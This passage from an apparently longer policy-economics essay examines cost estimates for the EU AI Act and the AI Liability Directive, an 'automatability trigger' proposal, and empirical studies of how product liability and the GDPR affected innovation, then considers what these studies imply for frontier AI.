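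The study does the same addition, however. For a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system, it puts the cost of the first year and the first product at €264,400 to €401,450. The Center mistakenly applied that figure to small businesses, which it defined, according to Tech Monitor, as firms with up to 50 employees or €10m in turnover. For a firm with 50 employees, the study estimates €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the firm already has a quality management system. The Center's figure was therefore about a quarter too high for a firm without such a system and about double the estimate for a firm with one.

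These numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. They come mainly from one expert on health software at Philips, who based them on the EU's rules for medical devices. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought the numbers were realistic. The calculation for smaller firms assumes that, for most set-up costs, half is the same for every firm and half rises with the number of employees.

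The EU-wide totals exclude the cost of quality management systems. According to ITIF, Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have such a system. That is plausible for manufacturers of medical devices or machinery but less so for software start-ups, and Renda and colleagues say that small firms are less likely to have one. If 1,000 firms each had to spend €250,000 on a system, that would add €250m in the first year, about a third of the upper estimate for 2025.

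A cost that is mostly fixed also favours large firms. A company with ten high-risk products can spread the cost of one quality management system across all of them, but a start-up with a single product has to recover the whole cost from that product's sales.

### What the estimates leave out

Renda and colleagues leave out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which vary too much between firms, and what a firm loses while waiting for the certification it needs to sell its product. Their unit costs are mostly for an industry that has already adjusted to the law, so they understate costs in the first few years, when staff need training and the few qualified certification bodies can charge more.

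The largest omission is probably the products that firms give up. Some businesses told the researchers that they might avoid regulated kinds of AI altogether. The study correctly notes that this would lower total compliance costs, but this is a weakness in the method, because a rule so strict that every firm gave up would have a compliance cost of zero. If a firm abandons a harmless product that would have earned it €50,000 in profit and given its customers €100,000 of value beyond the price, society loses €150,000. Yet the estimated cost of the law falls by €29,277, because one fewer unit has to comply.

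Shavell's welfare measure would count the lost product as a cost and any harm avoided as a benefit. The UK government's *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for Artificial Intelligence Governance* makes a related criticism of the EU study. It says that calculating compliance costs is an important first step but leaves out the effects on small firms, consumer prices, trust in AI and uncertainty in the market.

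The estimates also leave out the benefits of the AI Act. Renda and colleagues describe in detail the harms that the law might reduce, including discrimination, intrusive surveillance, manipulated elections and unsafe medical software, but they do not give them a money value, so nobody can subtract the costs from the benefits. Some of these harms could be priced at least roughly, such as the earnings a person loses when a biased system wrongly rejects them for a job. Putting a price on a fair trial or a free election is much harder.

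In the upper estimate for 2025, compliance and certification together cost about €37,000 per high-risk unit. The Act would be worth that cost if it prevented more than €37,000 of harm per unit on average, for instance by lowering the chance of a €1m harm by more than 3.7 percentage points. That seems unlikely for a film recommender but might be easy for software that helps to diagnose cancer. Regulating only some uses therefore makes economic sense even without an estimate of the benefits, provided that lawmakers choose the right ones.

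The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews impact assessments before publication. It approved the AI Act's assessment in its second opinion (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2021).

### Putting a price on legal certainty

The AI Liability Directive would have harmonised some of the rules under which people across the EU can sue for harm that involves AI and is someone's fault. The European Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022, together with its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) had rated a draft of the assessment "positive with reservations".

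The gains in the assessment came from legal certainty. According to the opening recitals of the proposal, *EU AI Liability Directive*, common rules should make the law more predictable and put firms in different countries on an equal footing, which should help them produce and sell AI across the single market.

Common liability rules could save firms money. For example, a hypothetical firm that sells software in ten EU countries pays €20,000 in each for advice on how the courts would treat an accident. If common rules meant that it needed only three such opinions, it would save €140,000. Common rules might also persuade a second firm to enter eight of the countries that it had avoided because it could not predict its liability there.

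Estimating the second gain for the whole EU takes at least three numbers: the size of the AI market, the share of sales that uncertainty prevents, and the part of those sales that the directive would allow. If the market is €40bn, uncertainty prevents 1% of sales, and the directive allows half of them, the gain in sales is €200m. If uncertainty prevents 3%, the gain is €600m. The market forecast is uncertain, but analysts can later compare it with real sales. The share of sales prevented is probably the least reliable of the three numbers, because nobody can observe sales that never happened.

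The directive would have harmonised only certain aspects of fault-based liability. Firms would still have needed advice on the rest of each country's law, which would have limited the certainty the directive could provide.

Economic models of liability emphasise that the threat of damages makes developers more careful, which is a separate benefit from legal certainty. An estimate based only on legal certainty would miss that benefit, and would value clear rules the same whether or not they deterred anyone.

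### When governments narrow or postpone a rule

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) reports that California put the initial cost of complying with its Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 at about $55bn. The state's privacy agency later drafted rules on automated decisions and revised its estimate of their cost after narrowing them.

Narrowing a rule reduces the number of systems it covers, the same input that caused the dispute over the AI Act. In the example with 20,000 systems, cutting the covered share from 15% to 5% reduces the estimate from €72m to €24m, while the cost per system stays the same. Whether society gains the €48m difference depends on how much harm the rule would have prevented from the 2,000 systems that no longer have to comply. Narrowing the rule saves €28m overall if that harm is €10,000 per system, but loses €32m if it is €40,000.

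The same test applies to the savings that the EU claimed for its simplification package of 2025 and 2026, which included postponing the high-risk rules. Based on the cost study's figures for 2025, a one-year delay would save firms between €347m and €726m in compliance costs, or up to about €1.5bn including certification. The actual saving would be smaller because firms could not recover what they had already spent on quality management systems. The delay also removes a year of protection, whose value the original estimate did not include. If the rules would have prevented more than about €37,000 of harm per unit, the delay costs society more than it saves firms.

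### Using AI to comply with AI rules

Compliance costs could also fall without any change in the rules. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, but in a January 2026 working paper for the research group LawAI they agree that AI agents will do much of the work the rules require. They list tasks such as testing models for weaknesses, running safety evaluations, following changes in the law, writing transparency reports, training employees and answering regulators. Physical tasks, such as guarding a data centre, would remain.

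The AI Act study gives a rough idea of how much using AI for compliance work could save. Before deducting the cost of what firms already do, complying and getting certified costs €52,277 for a unit that needs a completely new certification. This includes €15,777 for 493 hours of the firm's own work. If AI did all of that work for free, the cost would fall by 30%. If it also replaced the extra staff, the saving would be 55%, but some of those staff provide human oversight, and replacing them would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

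Most of the remaining €23,700 is the certification body's fee, which would fall only if the certifier automated its own work and passed on the savings. O'Keefe and Frazier also argue that automated compliance works best when regulators responsibly automate their own work.

They disagree with the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects AI to bring compliance costs close to zero. They think that more of these costs will remain than he expects, and that compliance is only part of what regulation costs. Firms also lose whatever they would have earned by using the same money and people elsewhere, and over many years this loss may be larger than the compliance costs because growth compounds.

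Their most original proposal is an "automatability trigger". Lawmakers would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only when AI tools could bring the cost of compliance below a set level. This would reduce the risk of regulating too early and help small firms, which find fixed costs hardest to bear.

Setting the trigger at the right compliance cost requires an estimate of the harm the rule would prevent, which the AI Act study did not provide. For example, a rule might prevent €30,000 of harm per system each year, while complying costs €40,000 in the first year and €10,000 less each year after that. The rule would break even in the second year and be worth having from the third, when complying costs €20,000. If lawmakers set the trigger at €10,000, the rule would not start until the fourth year, and society would lose €10,000 per system by waiting.

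The trigger also depends on the cost of compliance, not on the level of danger. This matters little if compliance tools arrive before dangerous systems do. O'Keefe and Frazier have some reason to hope they will, because the same progress that makes AI riskier should also make it better at compliance work. But a company that would rather not face the rule has little reason to build the tools that would bring it into force. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments give targeted support to the development of such tools.

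## What earlier liability and privacy rules did to innovation

Models of liability, taxes and safety rules all assume that firms change their behavior when harm or compliance becomes more expensive. Forecasts of compliance costs, like those for the AI Act, cannot test this assumption because officials make them before the rules apply. Economists have tested it by studying older industries, especially medical devices, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

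### Whether liability slows innovation or redirects it

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, a book chapter on AI and tort law, start with a simple model of a firm that could replace its current product with a new one. The firm chooses x, the chance that its research succeeds, and a higher x costs more. Its best choice is

x = bN − bO + (rO − rN)H

where b is a product's profit before liability, r is the chance that it injures someone, and H is the expected legal cost of an injury. N stands for the new product and O for the old one. Suppose that research costs $50m times x². Each extra $1m that the new product would earn compared with the old one then raises x by one percentage point. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

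| Product | Profit before liability | Chance of injury | Chance that research succeeds, no liability | Chance that research succeeds, $100m liability per injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current product | $30m | 20% | – | – |
| Riskier replacement | $60m | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Safer replacement | $50m | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Liability slows research on riskier products and speeds up research on safer ones. Its net effect on innovation depends on which kind of project firms have more of, so it can only be determined from data.

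*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compares large US manufacturers in the early 1980s. Firms with higher expected liability costs spent more on research relative to their size, but firms with very high costs spent less. At the average level of liability, the increase was 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on production methods, which suggests that firms were designing safer products. But the paper compares different firms over the same few years, so the link may not be causal. A firm that launches many new products might do more research and also pay more for liability insurance.

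Galasso and Luo avoided this problem in an earlier study of US states that capped what patients could win from doctors for non-economic harm, such as pain. Between 1985 and 2005, a cap reduced medical device patents by 15% on average. The fall was largest in fields where patients sue most often, and the most valuable patents did not decline. They attribute the fall to doctors buying fewer devices that help them avoid mistakes when they have less to fear from lawsuits. Tsoy's model relies on the same kind of demand from deployers.

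Firms may invest in safety even when the law does not change. In 2009, a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT scans. The press covered this and similar accidents widely. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that patents on radiation safety then more than doubled relative to patents on other features of the same machines. Some of the new technology was simple, such as high-dose alerts. Manufacturers also revived a long-shelved method of building images from X-rays that was slower and produced worse images but used much lower doses.

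The accidents led manufacturers to redesign their machines as well as add warnings, which is encouraging for Weil's near-miss proposal. But the manufacturers were responding to demand from hospitals, whose own patients bore the risk, rather than to damages. Customers might not pay as much to protect strangers.

### When a supplier leaves the market

Liability had a different effect on medical implants. Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after surgeons discovered its implants were breaking up. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont's total revenue from these implants had been a few thousand dollars. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40m.

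DuPont and several other large firms stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, measured what happened to inventions that depended on these materials. They sorted nearly 47,000 US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical categories. They then compared the change in patenting in categories that consisted mostly of implants with the change in the rest, a difference-in-differences design that cancels out anything affecting both groups equally. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the subject of most of the lawsuits, because patients' fears or the makers' own legal risk could explain a fall in patenting there.

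The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. If the gap between them had then stayed the same, each implant category would have averaged 1.54 new patents a year. The actual average was about 0.98, or 36% lower. The gap widened until 1995, when it was about four times as large as in 1990.

Implant patenting fell among both small and large firms, and the fall included both valuable and minor patents. Applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new implants fell too. But foreign firms reduced their implant patenting much less than US firms did. Foreign firms selling in the US market faced much the same demand and product liability law, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. This suggests that the shortage of materials was an important cause of the fall. Some firms may have moved their research from implants to other devices,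 which would exaggerate the fall, but Galasso and Luo estimate that this accounts for at most 17% of the effect.

DuPont's own research on the materials did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of its market. The firms whose innovation fell most were therefore not the ones whose liability had risen most.

In Tsoy's model, the split of liability would not have mattered, because the supplier would have charged more to cover the risk. That result requires the two sides to agree on a price for the risk. In this case, suppliers would have had to negotiate, for very little revenue, with many small buyers about a danger that nobody could estimate.

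In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Within about five years, implant patenting had recovered to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence that the exemption caused the recovery, because implant makers were also finding new suppliers and offering them stronger guarantees. Patenting never rose above its earlier level, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

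Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1bn a year or more. That figure does not fully account for the injuries those devices might have caused, so it cannot show whether society lost overall. Vitek's implants had FDA approval and a good reputation among surgeons before they failed.

### What happens to the firms that are sued

The implant study concerns a supplier that had not made the faulty product, while *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024 working paper, published in a journal in 2026) examines mass lawsuits against manufacturers. The paper follows 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product of the kind at issue. Rivals selling the same kind of product also applied less often, but the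 drop was smaller.

The effect did not spread to other types of device, even closely related ones. Patenting did not slow, and firms began introducing products again soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during or after a lawsuit were safer than earlier ones, judging by the severity of the accidents that hospitals and manufacturers reported. This looks much closer to what economists want from liability than the implant case does.

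One reason for the pause is that lawyers advise firms to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit, because the change may suggest that the original was defective. An AI developer given similar advice might delay a safety fix.

Public access to accident reports also affects how much liability firms face. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept accident reports on about 100 kinds of device in a database that the public could not see. Galasso and Luo find that the likelihood of lawsuits depended significantly on whether such reports were public. California's requirement that AI developers report critical safety incidents may therefore strengthen liability much more if the state publishes the reports than if it keeps them confidential.

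### App closures and venture deals after the GDPR

The GDPR resembles many AI rules more closely than product liability does, because it imposes duties on firms before any harm occurs. App developers, for example, must ask customers for permission to use their data for targeted advertising. Fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue.

In the working paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Their estimated model of which apps people choose and when developers launch new ones implies that the law reduced both app use and consumer surplus by about a third in the long run.

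The loss of new apps probably matters more than the closures, because many of the apps that left may have had few users. If one launch in 1,000 becomes popular and nobody can predict which, halving the launches halves the number of popular apps.

The estimate of a one-third loss leaves out the value of privacy, which the law aimed to protect. The remaining apps did become less intrusive, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Google was also removing low-quality apps from its store during the same period, so without more data from the company, outsiders cannot easily tell how many apps left because of the law.

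*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture investment in Europe with investment in the United States and elsewhere. After the regulation took effect in 2018, European technology ventures made fewer deals and raised less money relative to ventures outside Europe. The effect was strongest for new firms, firms that rely on data and firms that sell to consumers.

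In the working paper *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined which investors pulled back. The number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. EU investors did not significantly reduce their investment in EU ventures. The US pullback amounted to about $1.6bn a year and eased over time.

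These comparisons can overstate the loss if money moves to the comparison group. Suppose investors make 100 deals a month in each region, and the law leads them to move ten from the EU to the United States. EU deals fall by 10% but end up 18% below the US number, even though worldwide investment has not changed. The lost deals harm Europe whether the money moves elsewhere or is never invested, but the difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether regulation reduces innovation overall.

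Economists also worry that such rules favour large firms. The evidence is indirect, because it covers investment and inventions rather than market share. New ventures lost the most investment after the GDPR. In the implant study, patenting fell by about 18% at the six largest patent holders and by 21% to 38% in broader groups of small, medium and large ones. After the CT accidents, new firms entered the market, but the largest manufacturers increased their share of new inventions. These findings fit the concern that large firms cope better with a new risk or a fixed cost.

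### Evidence on AI laws

AI-specific laws are too recent to have been studied this thoroughly. The study of app closures covers about 17 months after the GDPR took effect. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only in August 2026, so a comparable period will end in January 2028. The US state laws are less than a year old or not yet in force, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

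Researchers could look for changes in investment since the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, because investors may react to a law before it applies, but they would probably find too little to draw conclusions. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the GDPR had much weaker effects between its adoption in 2016 and the date it began to apply in 2018 than it did afterwards.

Finding a comparison group will also be harder. The largest AI developers sell worldwide, so a law in one large market may change what they do everywhere. Developers below a law's threshold could serve as a comparison, but they differ from the largest firms in many other ways. Firms may also ignore the law, and a study would then reflect weak enforcement more than the cost of complying.

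### What carries over to frontier AI

The implant case is probably the closest parallel to general-purpose AI because a model developer, like DuPont, sells one input to many industries, some much riskier than others. Galasso and Luo identify AI as a field where the same problem could naturally arise, especially where many customers are start-ups that would go bankrupt after a large claim. If a small medical software firm failed, its patients might sue the developer of the underlying model. That developer might then forbid medical uses, even safe ones.

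But DuPont gave up almost nothing by leaving the implant market. An AI developer that expected large profits from medicine would have more reason to stay, charge enough to cover the risk and make its model safer. Leaving a risky industry would do little to reduce dangers that come from the model itself, such as the theft of its weights.

The GDPR results apply better to small firms that build AI products than to frontier laboratories. A modest compliance cost can exceed everything a small app will ever earn, so its developer withdraws the app. The same cost is negligible for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The finding that a third of apps disappeared is therefore no reason to expect the same of frontier models.

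Medicine also moves slowly compared with AI. The lawsuits against device makers lasted seven years on average, and the implant industry took about five years to recover after Congress changed the law. In the race model with an 18-month takeoff, a court would rule long after the dangerous period had ended. Liability could still be useful because firms can react quickly to the fear of future lawsuits. Implant patenting began to fall in the year that Vitek failed, long before the courts had decided most of the cases. However, the firms in these studies had just seen a competitor or customer go bankrupt.

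Patents and product launches may also be poorer measures of innovation in AI, where companies keep many methods secret and update their models often. A rise in published safety research could mean that a developer was doing more of it or only publishing more of it.

None of the studies covers a catastrophe. Thousands of people sued over jaw and breast implants, and the CT overdoses in Los Angeles harmed or endangered a few hundred, but courts, hospitals and regulators could investigate these accidents and learn from them. Vitek's bankruptcy shows that a firm can cause more harm than it can pay for, but not how a developer behaves when the worst outcome would do damage worth a hundred times its wealth and has never happened.

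The absence of a catastrophe from the data also biases any attempt to weigh costs against benefits. Suppose a rule costs AI developers $500m a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1tn catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4%. The reduction is worth $1bn a year, so the rule is a good one. Yet a researcher who studied ten years of data would have about a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe without the rule and a 96% chance with it. The researcher would easily find the $5bn of costs but almost certainly not the $10bn of benefits.
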